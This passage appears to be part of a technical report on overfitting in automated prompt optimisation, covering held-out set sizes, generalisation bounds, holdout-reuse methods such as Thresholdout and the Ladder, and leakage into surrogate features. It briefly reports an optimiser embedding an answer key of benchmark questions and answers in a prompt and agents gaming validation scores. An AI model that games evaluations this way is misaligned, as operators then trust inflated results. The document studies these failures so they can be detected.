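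A report whose answer is wrong scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted average of four things: whether the cited links exist in the collection, whether the cited pages are relevant, whether they support the specific claims, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Language models judge relevance and support. The feedback and validation sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 other topics.

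In the main run, GEPA produced six rewrites. The best one raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the held-out tasks, the same prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. A team that reported its validation result would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6. The improvement was still real, and two further runs with different random seeds confirmed it.

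| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The gap between the two columns varies from about 0.03 to 0.16, so an operator cannot measure it once and subtract it from later validation scores. The validation gains also rank some runs in the wrong order. Run 1 did better than run 3 on validation but worse on new topics.

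Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the validation tasks were about different articles from the feedback tasks. Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompt were an answer key, which paired questions from the feedback set with their exact answers and source addresses. The key did not help even on the 24 questions it covered, where the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

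Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with noisy judges, and their results support this explanation. Their reported effect size implies that the change in score per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average change over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. Picking the best of six equally good rewrites would add about 0.08 to the measured improvement if their errors were independent, which is most of the 0.123 gap in the first run. Validation tasks that happened to be easy to improve could explain the rest.

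An answer key did nothing here because the research agent already answered 92% of the feedback questions correctly before the optimisation, and most of its score depended on citations, which a memorised answer does not improve. Leaked items raised the hearsay score by more than 20 points because the hearsay prompt started at 69% on yes-or-no questions, so there was much more to gain from fitting the individual cases. An answer key is therefore most dangerous where the target model often gets the answer wrong and the score depends mostly on that answer.

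The useful part of the winning prompt was a short list of rules telling the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages from the collection. Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key, kept these rules, and scored the result on 100 held-out tasks. This version recovered 0.047 of the full prompt's gain of 0.083, or 57%.

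The recipe they call hand-written is an edited version of the prompt the search found. Nobody tested whether an expert would have thought of the same rules beforehand, so they go a little too far in concluding that a practitioner who wrote down the rules would get most of the benefit without a search. The 57% is also rough. With 100 tasks, the confidence interval for the recipe's gain over the starting prompt runs from −0.011 to 0.106, and the full prompt's lead over the recipe could be zero as well.

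### Optimisers that receive only a score

GEPA's optimiser model normally gets a comment on each part of the score, such as which cited page failed to support its claim. In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with a single number. They ran GEPA with each type of feedback on two random seeds and scored the resulting prompts on 120 held-out tasks.

The held-out score rose by 0.075 on average with the separate comments. With a single number it fell by 0.021, even though the validation score rose by 0.040. Changing the precision of the scores mattered much less. A coarser score with comments gave a gain of 0.079, and averaging three gradings gave 0.059.

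This seems to be a problem for ReElicit and OPRO, which work only from scores. A score of 0.71 doesn't show whether the links were broken or the claims unsupported, so the model is more likely to attribute the score to the wrong part of the prompt, which is how causal Goodhart begins.

But each setting had only two seeds. In one of the two runs with a single number, GEPA accepted no rewrites, so the negative average comes almost entirely from the other run. That run must have lost about 0.04 on the held-out tasks, where the standard error is roughly 0.03. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that comments help, but weak evidence that optimising without them does harm.

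ReElicit also uses its scores differently from GEPA, which rewrites one prompt after looking at three tasks and has little information without comments. ReElicit compares up to 25 prompts, each scored on hundreds of questions, so its scores are much less noisy and it can look for patterns across them. Wang and colleagues' search over fixed features also learned only from scores, and its lead over EvoPrompt held on separate test questions. Learning only from scores has an advantage, because a model that never reads the questions cannot write their answers into a prompt.

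Whether ReElicit's gains carry over to new questions remains unknown, though Lin and colleagues do recommend held-out evaluation to anyone who deploys the method.

### How large the gap is in other studies

Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments cover five benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the optimiser model, two smaller models as targets and up to three rounds of rewriting per run. In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation set and 5.2 points on the held-out set. About two-thirds of the gain carried over, much better than in the research agent's first run. From the second round on, the optimiser model could also read the validation items whose results had changed, which probably made the gap between the two gains larger than selection alone would have.

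Individual results varied widely around the average. On general knowledge questions, the two gains were almost equal, at 2.9 and 2.6 points. On a task about removing private details from requests, one target model gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on the held-out set. On the hearsay task, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points on validation, where it reached 96%, but only 2 points on the held-out set.

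In that last case, the new prompt changed the results on 13 of the 49 held-out items, but the net gain was only one because seven went from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of changed results churn, and in five of their nine combinations of benchmark and model it was at least five times the net change. A company that replaces a working prompt should look at the items that became worse, since an unchanged average doesn't help customers who relied on those answers. Some churn is noise in the target model. When Mitra and Mahmud ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 items, one result changed.

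A small validation set can also hide a large difference between two prompts. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimised the prompts of a panel of three language-model agents that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Two optimised versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out items, one version scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%. With 24 items, each item is worth 4.2 points and the standard error of a score is almost 10 points. An operator with only the development scores would have had to choose between the two versions at random, with a one in two chance of releasing the one that did worse than the original.

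In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) found almost no gap between agreement on the items used to revise a prompt and agreement on items set aside. Murin used three differently worded prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries. One prompt kept disagreeing with the other two, so an automated loop had a language model rewrite it. Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. After the loop finished, the typical kappa was 0.70 both on the 150 summaries used for the rewriting and on 150 others that Murin consulted only once.

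This is a good example of how to use a held-out set, but it is a mild test of overfitting. The loop ran for two iterations and changed only one of the three prompts, so it had few chances to pick a version that scored well by chance. The result is also a median over many facts and pairs of prompts, including the pair the loop never changed. The loop reduced the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75, but Murin does not report whether that reduction carried over to the held-out set. Agreement also doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since all three prompts can produce the same mistake.

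These results fit the selection calculation fairly well. The gap tends to be large when the optimiser picks from several candidates using a few dozen items, and small when it makes few choices.

### How many held-out items to set aside

The held-out set has to be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would justify changing the prompt. Both prompts should face the same items, because the comparison then depends only on the items where their results differ. For items that are either right or wrong, the number needed is roughly:

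items = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gain in accuracy and c is the share of items whose result changes in either direction (the churn divided by the set size). The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a test at the usual 5% significance level. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, c ranged from 6% to 35%.

| True gain | Items needed if 10% of results change | Items needed if 25% change |
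|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 780 |
| 10 points | 70 | 190 |

By this measure, most held-out sets in the literature are too small. Mitra and Mahmud had between 30 and 66 items for each separately optimised task, enough to confirm a gain of 24 points but not one of 5. For graded scores like the research agent's, the calculation uses the standard deviation of the change per task instead. Confirming a gain of 0.079 with a standard deviation of 0.32 takes about 130 tasks, and confirming half that gain takes about 515. Lumer and colleagues' choice to set aside 500 tasks was therefore sensible.

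Items from the same topic are not fully independent, so the number of topics also matters. Lumer and colleagues calculated their confidence interval as if all 500 tasks were independent, although there were about two per topic. In the worst case, both tasks on a topic would always change together, and the set would carry only as much information as 254 independent tasks. The interval would then run from about 0.04 to 0.12, still clearly above zero. A set of 500 questions from ten documents would be far less informative.

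These figures also assume that only one new prompt reaches the final test. Ji tested seven alternatives on the same 120 items, and the best one beat the original prompts by 5.8 points, with a p-value of 0.016. A gain that large would be rare from a single useless prompt, but it is much less surprising as the best of seven. After Ji corrected for the number of alternatives, the p-value rose to about 0.11. A second set of 120 items then gave a gain of 5.0 points, which is better evidence because the choice had already been made.

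A small team may struggle to find enough items. If it has only 200 in total, it is still better to set some aside than to let the optimiser use them all. The final test will be able to detect only large gains, but the team will know how uncertain its result is.

### Mathematical guarantees for optimised prompts

In principle, a team could do without a held-out set if it had a mathematical limit on how much a prompt can overfit. Such limits are called generalisation bounds. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, derive bounds for prompts from a theory known as PAC-Bayes. A standard bound of this type, for a single prompt, is:

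true error ≤ measured error + √((−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

Here, m is the number of items, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and P is the probability that a language model assigned to the exact text of the prompt before the run. A short, natural prompt has a much higher P than a long or peculiar one, so its bound is tighter. The idea is that an optimiser has few natural prompts to choose from but an enormous number of peculiar ones, so a peculiar prompt is more likely to have scored best by luck.

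Madras and colleagues tested this on detecting hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. They raised P by first giving the language model a sentence about the task, and had the optimiser minimise the bound instead of the error. This produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% on the training examples and 11.2% on the test examples. An optimiser that maximised accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt that lists protected characteristics and mentions the intent to cause harm. That prompt had an error of 8.7% on the training examples but 14.1% on the test examples.

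This is the pattern expected from overfitting, although the confidence intervals of the test errors overlap. It suggests that preferring short, plain prompts may be useful. The bounds are too loose to rely on. For the short prompt, the upper bound on the true error was 46.8%, about four times the error on the test examples. For the long prompt it was 163%, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Madras and colleagues note that Akinwande and colleagues (2023) had obtained bounds within a few points of the true error, but with much larger sets of examples.

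Real system prompts are far longer than these. Suppose a prompt has 300 words and −ln P is 900, or 3 per word. With 250 items and a 10% risk of failure, the formula adds about 135 percentage points to the measured error, and reducing that to 10 points would take more than 45,000 items. If the 250 items are instead held out until the prompt is fixed, the term with P disappears and the margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), or about 7 points, however long the prompt is. For most teams, a held-out set is the only practical way to get a guarantee.

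### Tasks from a different source

Both the bounds and the held-out test assume that future items will come from the same source as the old ones. Lumer and colleagues separated their topics carefully, but all 548 tasks came from one frozen collection of news articles. One of the rules GEPA discovered was to cite only pages from that collection. The rule helps on every held-out task because a link to any other page counts as broken. On the open web, it would stop the agent from citing good sources.

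Memorised answers can fail in a similar way. The research agent's answer key included the date of a central bank's policy decision and the number of languages a certain model supports. Such facts can be correct for every item collected this year and wrong next year. Lumer and colleagues point out that a memorised answer keeps scoring well until the fact changes, and that old test items will not reveal the change. They expect the problem to be worse in narrow fields where the same names keep coming up, which describes most customer support.

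A second held-out set can catch some of these failures if it differs from the first in a way that matters for the prompt's use. The simplest way to build one is to set aside all items from the last month before the run starts. Other options are items from a different customer group, product or publisher. The designers should report the second set's score separately, since averaging the two sets would hide any difference between them. If a prompt gains 8 points on the familiar source and loses 3 on the new one, it probably relies on something specific to the familiar source. For prompts in long-term use, Lumer and colleagues recommend repeating the held-out test on a schedule with newly collected items.

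## During the run: limiting how often the held-out set is consulted

New test items are expensive, especially if people have to label them, so an operator with a good held-out set will want to use it more than once. Checking after every round could also reveal overfitting early. But the operator will act on the results. If the held-out score falls in round 3 and the operator goes back to the prompt from round 2, the operator has used the held-out items to help choose that prompt, and part of its held-out score is luck.

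The same happens if held-out results decide which feature set to keep or when to end the run. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a paper on machine-learning competitions, treats early stopping as a version of the problem that organisers face when entrants keep resubmitting. Adaptive data analysis is the study of such problems, where each step depends on the results of earlier steps on the same data. Because this dependence is what makes held-out scores unreliable, a program can safely score every prompt on the held-out items if it hides the results until the run is over and nobody then uses them to pick a different prompt.

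### How small pieces of luck add up

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who reuses a held-out set. The simulation used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted on each example. It scored over 63% on the held-out set.

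Simple selection cannot cause an inflation of 13 points with so many examples, since picking the best of 30 useless classifiers would add only about 1 point. The analyst's method causes more inflation because each of the 500 attributes passed the held-out check partly by luck, and the vote adds up the effects of that luck.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler attack on a competition's test set. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half the questions right, and answers each question by majority vote among them. By a rough calculation, with 250 random submissions to a test of 250 yes-or-no questions, the best submission should score about 59% and the majority vote about 71%.

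A prompt optimiser can do something similar. For example, ReElicit's drafting request includes an instruction for the optimiser model to combine the best patterns of the top prompts. The effect should be much weaker, because adding a phrase to a prompt gives far less precise control over the answers to particular questions than a vote does.

### Counting the prompts a run could have reached

One way to limit the damage is to restrict how many answers the optimiser gets from the held-out set, because this limits how many different prompts the run can end in. Suppose it gets only five pass/fail answers. These can form 32 different sequences, so if the random choices and other data are fixed, the run can end in at most 32 different prompts. The held-out items determine which of these prompts the run reaches, but they don't affect which prompts are among the 32. If the held-out score is accurate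 for all 32, it is accurate for the prompt the run ends in.

Dwork and colleagues use this argument, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the resulting bound. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|held-out score − score on all possible items| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of held-out items and M is the number of prompts the run could have reached. With 250 items and δ = 0.05, the margin for a single prompt fixed in advance is √(ln 40 / 500) = 0.086, or about 9 percentage points. The table gives the margin in percentage points for other uses of the held-out set, assuming five rounds and 30 prompts as in ReElicit.

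| Use of the held-out set | M | 250 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one finished prompt | 1 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Choose which of five rounds to stop at | 5 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Give five pass/fail answers | 32 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Choose the feature set in every round | 6,480 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Give 30 pass/fail answers | about 1 billion | 22.1 | 11.1 |
| Give 30 exact scores | 251³⁰ or 1,001³⁰ | 58.2 | 32.5 |

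(The feature row counts five candidate sets in the first round and six in each later round. In the last row, a score on 250 pass/fail items can take 251 different values, and a score on 1,000 items can take 1,001.)

After 30 exact scores have been released, the bound guarantees only a margin of 58 points, which is useless because a prompt that scored 80% could have a true accuracy of 22%. The actual error is probably much smaller. The bound allows for an optimiser that turns every digit of every score into a different prompt, whereas a real optimiser responds mostly to which prompts did better. For comparison, the expected inflation from picking the best of 30 useless prompts on 250 items was only 6.5 points.

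Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any single number. The margin depends on the logarithm of M, which measures how much information the held-out set has released. Replacing 30 exact scores with 30 pass/fail answers cuts the margin on 250 items from 58 points to 22. An operator who kept exact scores would need about 2,400 items to get a 22-point margin.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted analysts to be able to ask many questions of one held-out set. Their procedure, Thresholdout, reveals a held-out score only when the analyst seems to have overfitted. In a prompt optimiser, the validation set would take the place of their training set, and the procedure would work as follows:

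1. The operator chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, a noise level and a budget of alarms.
2. For each new prompt, the program calculates the score on the validation set and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the difference between the two scores with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the validation score. The optimiser already had that score, so it learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
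5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added, takes one alarm off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out item can influence the answers. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a method of protecting personal records. When the training and held-out scores agree, the answer reveals little about the held-out set, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of that set as long as disagreements are rare. In the simulation with random labels, a version of Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting.

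That simulation had 10,000 held-out examples. A typical prompt optimiser has far fewer, so the procedure suits it badly. If the validation and held-out sets have 250 items each and the true accuracy is around 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points even without overfitting. A threshold of 4 points would therefore set off a false alarm for more than a third of prompts. The formal guarantee requires about 6 million held-out items for 30 questions, a budget of five alarms and answers accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used lower values than the proof requires, and that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

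Their other procedure, SparseValidate, is easier to adopt. It accepts any yes-or-no question about the held-out set but limits the number of failures as well as the number of questions. If a run is limited to ten questions and must stop at the second failure, only 56 sequences of answers are possible instead of 1,024. The margin on 250 items is then 12.4 points, hardly more than for five unrestricted pass/fail answers.

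### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competition leaderboards. The program stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin, the program publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant does not learn the new submission's score. With a starting score of 60% and a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve at most eight times, which keeps the number of possible sequences of published scores small.

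The margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. A new submission has to beat the best one so far by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two. If a new prompt changes a quarter of the results on 250 items, s is about 0.5 and the prompt has to win by 3.2 points, or eight items. This margin is small enough that a prompt no better than the old one would clear it about 15% of the time, and Blum and Hardt call the test primarily heuristic. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the test still kept the error to what chance alone would produce, while exact scores became badly inflated.

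The Ladder gives less protection when submissions are compared on several scores instead of one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks that each cover several tasks. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's scores only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. The attacker's final entry then came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw the overall score only if it set a new record. These attacks used thousands of submissions, so they are a poor guide to a run with 30 prompts. But GEPA also uses this richer kind of feedback, because it favours prompts that lead on individual items of its selection set.

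Sharing a held-out set between runs also weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. A team that starts ten runs with different random seeds and keeps the best one is much like an entrant with ten accounts.

### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

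Two large studies from 2019 found little sign that years of reuse had made the best-known benchmarks in machine learning unreliable, although the theory suggests it should have. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had long used to compare models. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little substantial overfitting.

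One explanation, suggested earlier by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another, from Mania and colleagues, is that competing models make similar predictions, so testing a thousand models gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. The same is true of prompts for a single target model.

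Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words and so cannot contain much information about particular test items. They had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples for the classification tasks. The agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate data over up to several hundred attempts. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as those given exact scores, or slightly better, which is good evidence that withholding exact scores need not slow a search.

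### Automated search on smaller sets

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from automated search. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and each run reused the same 2,000 examples for 200 rounds. When the system accepted the best-scoring change each time, about 19% of the accepted changes were useless or harmful on 50,000 fresh examples. The program still improved overall, by about 7.5 points on the reused examples and 7.0 on the fresh ones.

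Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, shows the model only which change was accepted, if any, and generally requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. It made no false acceptances in 30 runs and reached the same final improvement with about three accepted changes per run instead of 13. But on a small set, the guarantee requires larger improvements than most prompt changes produce. With 250 items, five candidates per round and a quarter of results changing, their formula requires a true improvement of about 12 points in the first round and, after two acceptances, about 18 by the fifth.

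On very small sets, the validation score can become meaningless. In an experiment from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could test its methods on six models. Over 34 attempts, its average error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while its error on a seventh, held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is too few to tell how large this effect usually is.

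*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure for harnesses, the instructions and code that surround a model. An automated search tuned harnesses on 45 tasks, chose one using ten validation tasks and tested it on 34 others. The average test score was about 63% both before and after the search. With only ten validation tasks, the choice was probably close to random.

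Some of what looks like overfitting comes from inconsistent scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete in old Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers fixed the data, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, the average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final entry on unseen data made little further difference, so the researchers attribute the earlier decline to noisy scoring rather than memorised data. An operator should therefore fix the items, the grading program and the target model's settings before the first round.

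The size of the reused set explains much of the disagreement between these studies. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error of a score is at most 0.2 points, far less than the improvements researchers were looking for. On 250 items it is about 3 points, as large as many of the gains from a better prompt. Prompt optimisers usually work with sets of this size or smaller. They also tend to act on every score difference, while a researcher may wait for a clear improvement or try an idea that worked on other data. The good record of the large image benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a prompt optimiser can safely reuse a few hundred items.

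### A schedule for consulting the data

For a run of five rounds, an operator with about 500 held-out items could divide them at random, by topic, into a checking set and a final set of 250 each, and use them as follows:

| When | What to look at | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Validation scores, feature definitions, prediction errors | Operator and optimiser |
| After rounds 2, 3 and 4, if needed | One pass/fail answer from the checking set | Operator only |
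| Once, after the prompt is final | Exact scores of the starting and winning prompts on the final set | Everyone |

The operator should use the checking set to answer one question, fixed before the run, such as whether the current best prompt beats the starting prompt by more than s/√n. A script should calculate the answer and hide the exact scores. The operator should submit only one prompt per check, chosen on the validation set, because each extra candidate increases the number of possible outcomes.

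A single failure is weak evidence. If a quarter of the results change, a prompt that is truly 5 points better than the starting prompt will still fail this test about 28% of the time. A sensible rule is to end the run at the second failure and return the last prompt that passed. The test's pass or fail results then affect only which round's prompt the operator keeps, so they reveal very little about the held-out set. A pass does not rule out metric error.

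The operator could instead use all 500 items for both the checks and the final score. If the checks only decided which of five rounds to stop at, the worst-case margin of error on the final score would be 7.3 points, compared with 8.6 for a separate final set of 250. The separate set is still better for most teams, because its margin holds even if someone looked at the checking set more often than planned. A team with fewer than about 300 held-out items should skip the checks and save all the items for the final score.

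Another check uses no held-out items. Bertran and colleagues had a model summarise each successful strategy in a short message, then had a fresh agent try to reproduce the result from that message and the training data. In a separate experiment, they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. The agents overfitted badly at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproduction from a 128-token summary (roughly 100 words) failed at all 38, and at only six of the other 64. The operator of a prompt optimiser could have a fresh model write a new prompt from a short summary of the winning one and compare their scores on the validation set. Nobody has tested this on prompts, and a large drop could mean either that the winning prompt was overfitted or that the summary left out something useful.

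The final set needs replacing as soon as anyone uses its results to change the prompt, the features or the optimiser's settings, which commonly happens when a team starts another run after a disappointing final score. It also needs replacing if the optimiser model has read any of the items, or if the team has used them to choose between runs. The old items can join the feedback or validation set of the next run. A team that expects to run the optimiser every few months should keep collecting and labelling items between runs so that a new final set is ready.

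## During the run: testing whether the features predict new prompts

A held-out score measures how well a finished prompt performs, but it does not show whether the features that guided the search were any good. A prompt can win because the optimiser model copied a phrase from an earlier prompt, while the features contributed nothing. Poor features send the search towards useless prompts and mislead the operator about why the winner works. ReElicit tests its features by cross-validation, but the scores leak into that test.

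### How the scores leak into the features

Cross-validation is a fair test only if nothing in the surrogate depends on the held-out scores. In ReElicit, the features can depend on those scores, because the optimiser model defines the features by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring prompts.

Suppose the three best of ten prompts all mention tone by coincidence. The optimiser model defines a feature called "attention to tone" and then rates all ten prompts on it accurately, without access to the scores. The program hides each score in turn and predicts it quite well, because the model chose the feature to match those scores. Leaving the scores out of the rating request does not prevent this.

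*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that genetics researchers made the same mistake around 2000. They picked a few genes out of thousands to tell tumours from normal tissue, then cross-validated a classifier that used only those genes. On 62 colon samples with measurements of 2,000 genes, a three-gene classifier tested this way had a cross-validation error of 6.5%. The error was about 15% when Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes afresh each time they held out some samples.

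They also randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so no gene could carry information about them. The usual cross-validation still gave an error close to zero for 128 selected genes, and about 10% for only eight. Choosing the genes afresh gave an error of between 40% and 45%, as expected for a classifier that has learned nothing.

The statistician David Freedman described a related effect in 1983. Variables with no connection to an outcome often look highly significant when a dataset has about as many variables as rows (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010, *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*). Freedman used 100 rows and 51 columns of random numbers. If one column is the outcome, the other 50 should appear to explain about half of its variation.

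Tuning even a few settings can cause the problem. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier on 64 examples, changing its settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error, and repeated this on 1,000 different samples. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later steps only fitted peculiarities of the sample.

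In another of their experiments, the classifier could estimate a separate sensitivity for each feature. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, this lowered the cross-validation criterion by 13%, but the error on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. ReElicit's surrogate also has a separate sensitivity for each feature. With two or three features, it has far fewer settings to overfit, but at most 25 scores to fit them to.

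### The best of 25 useless features

A calculation shows how strong a meaningless feature can look. By the second round, ReElicit has ten scored prompts, and the optimiser model has proposed ten sets of two or three features, or about 25 features in total. Suppose that none of these features is related to the scores, that the features are independent of each other, and that the scores follow a normal distribution.

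A single useless feature then has a correlation with the ten scores that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33. Among 25 such features, the highest correlation averages 0.62. A surrogate can also use a feature that goes with low scores, and the strongest of the 25 correlations in either direction averages 0.69.

| Scored prompts | Strongest of 10 useless features | Strongest of 25 useless features |
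|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Cross-validation does not expose such a feature. If the surrogate is a straight line fitted to the strongest of 25 features on ten prompts, its cross-validation error is about a third lower than the error from predicting the average score every time. On new prompts, its error would be about 60% higher than that of predicting the average. (A Gaussian process is usually more cautious than a straight line, so both figures would probably be smaller for ReElicit.)

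There are fewer than 25 independent features, since the optimiser model often proposes similar ones. But the model chooses features by comparing the best and worst prompts and picking out differences, so it is in effect searching through every property it could have named. The calculation could therefore be too low or too high.

The gap between cross-validation and test gains was much smaller on Butler and colleagues' credit risk task than on their emotion task. On the credit risk task, accuracy rose by about 4 or 5 points in cross-validation and by 3.7 on the test texts.

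### ReElicit's evidence for its features

Lin and colleagues report that re-elicited features had a lower cross-validation error than the first feature set, and that both did significantly better than predicting the average score. Freezing the features made no significant difference to the final scores, so the main evidence for re-elicitation is its lower cross-validation error.

But the comparison is uneven. By the last round, the optimiser model has defined new features with access to later scores, and the program has kept the set with the lowest cross-validation error, the same measure used in the comparison. The first feature set comes from only five seed prompts, and in the last round it has to predict the scores of 20 other prompts that had no influence on its definition. Re-elicited features would probably have a lower error even if they were no better at predicting new prompts.

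For the same reason, the first feature set's lead over the average is the more convincing result. It suggests that features defined from five scores still carry some information about later prompts, although part of the lead may come from the early rounds, where the seed prompts dominate.

Two other results from new prompts are together reasonable evidence that the features have some value. Prompts whose final ratings came closer to the surrogate's targets were more likely to beat the best score so far, and random targets led to lower final scores. If the features were meaningless, hitting the targets shouldn't matter. However, the first result could also have arisen because targets close to an already successful prompt are both easier to hit and more likely to produce a high score.

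### The sarcasm case

Lin and colleagues also describe how the features changed in one run on the sarcasm task. The table also gives the square root of each error. The published settings suggest that the errors are in units of accuracy. If so, the square root shows how far a prediction typically misses, in percentage points.

| Round | Scored prompts | Cross-validation error | Typical miss | Selected features |
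|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0612 | 25 | names cues to sarcasm; considers the speaker's intent and the audience |
| 3 | 15 | 0.0199 | 14 | names cues to sarcasm; describes the task simply; contrasts literal and figurative meaning |
| 5 | 25 | 0.0119 | 11 | contrasts literal and figurative meaning; names cues briefly; avoids the speaker's intent and wider context |

The error falls by four-fifths. This could reflect real learning, for example if prompts that focus on the speaker's intent do badly and the optimiser model detected this pattern once it had more scores. But the surrogate also had more data, predicting each score from only four others in round 1 and from 22 or 23 in round 5, so its error would probably have fallen with any useful features. Later prompts may also have had more similar scores, which are easier to predict, because the optimiser model wrote them with the best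 earlier prompts as examples. Finally, the program picked the lowest error from five feature sets in round 1 and from six in each later round, and the leak could have affected all of them.

The published figures can't separate these explanations. It would help to know the error from simply predicting the average score in each round of this run, but Lin and colleagues do not give it. Dividing the reported error by that figure would remove the effect of scores becoming more similar, but not the effect of selection.

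The reversal over the speaker's intent does not count against the surrogate, because a scale and its opposite contain the same information, and the surrogate estimates from the scores whether high ratings are good or bad. The reversal does undermine the explanation attached to each feature. In round 1, the optimiser model wrote that analysing intent is crucial for recognising sarcasm. By round 5, it had written that too much context causes needless complexity. Both explanations are plausible, so asking the model for a causal reason does little to keep out features that match the scores by chance.

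Guessing should get about 50% on this task, and the winning prompts averaged 55%, so a typical miss of 25 points means that some prompts scored far below guessing. The most likely cause is that the grading program, which looks for a letter in brackets such as "(A)", could not read some of the answers. A prompt that asks for an analysis of the speaker's intent might well make the target model write a discussion instead of a letter. If so, avoiding context predicts a high score because it keeps the answer in the right format, and the feature has little to do with sarcasm. This is a guess, but an operator could check it in minutes by reading some of the answers.

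Lin and colleagues took sensible precautions. They limited the number of features, compared the surrogate with a simple average, and used cross-validation instead of measuring the fit to known scores. Their limit of twelve scored prompts per request also helps, because in round 5 the optimiser model defines each new feature set without access to the scores of 13 of the 25 prompts. The protection is incomplete because the request also lists the current features, which earlier scores helped to shape, and the program chooses between the sets using all 25 scores. An operator can compare the surrogate's errors on the twelve prompts in the request with its errors on the other 13. For this comparison, the twelve should be chosen at random, since ReElicit's sampling favours the highest and lowest scores.

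### Defining the features again in each fold

The standard remedy is the one Ambroise and McLachlan used. Every step that uses the scores has to happen again without the hidden ones. For 25 scored prompts, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups of five and set one group aside.
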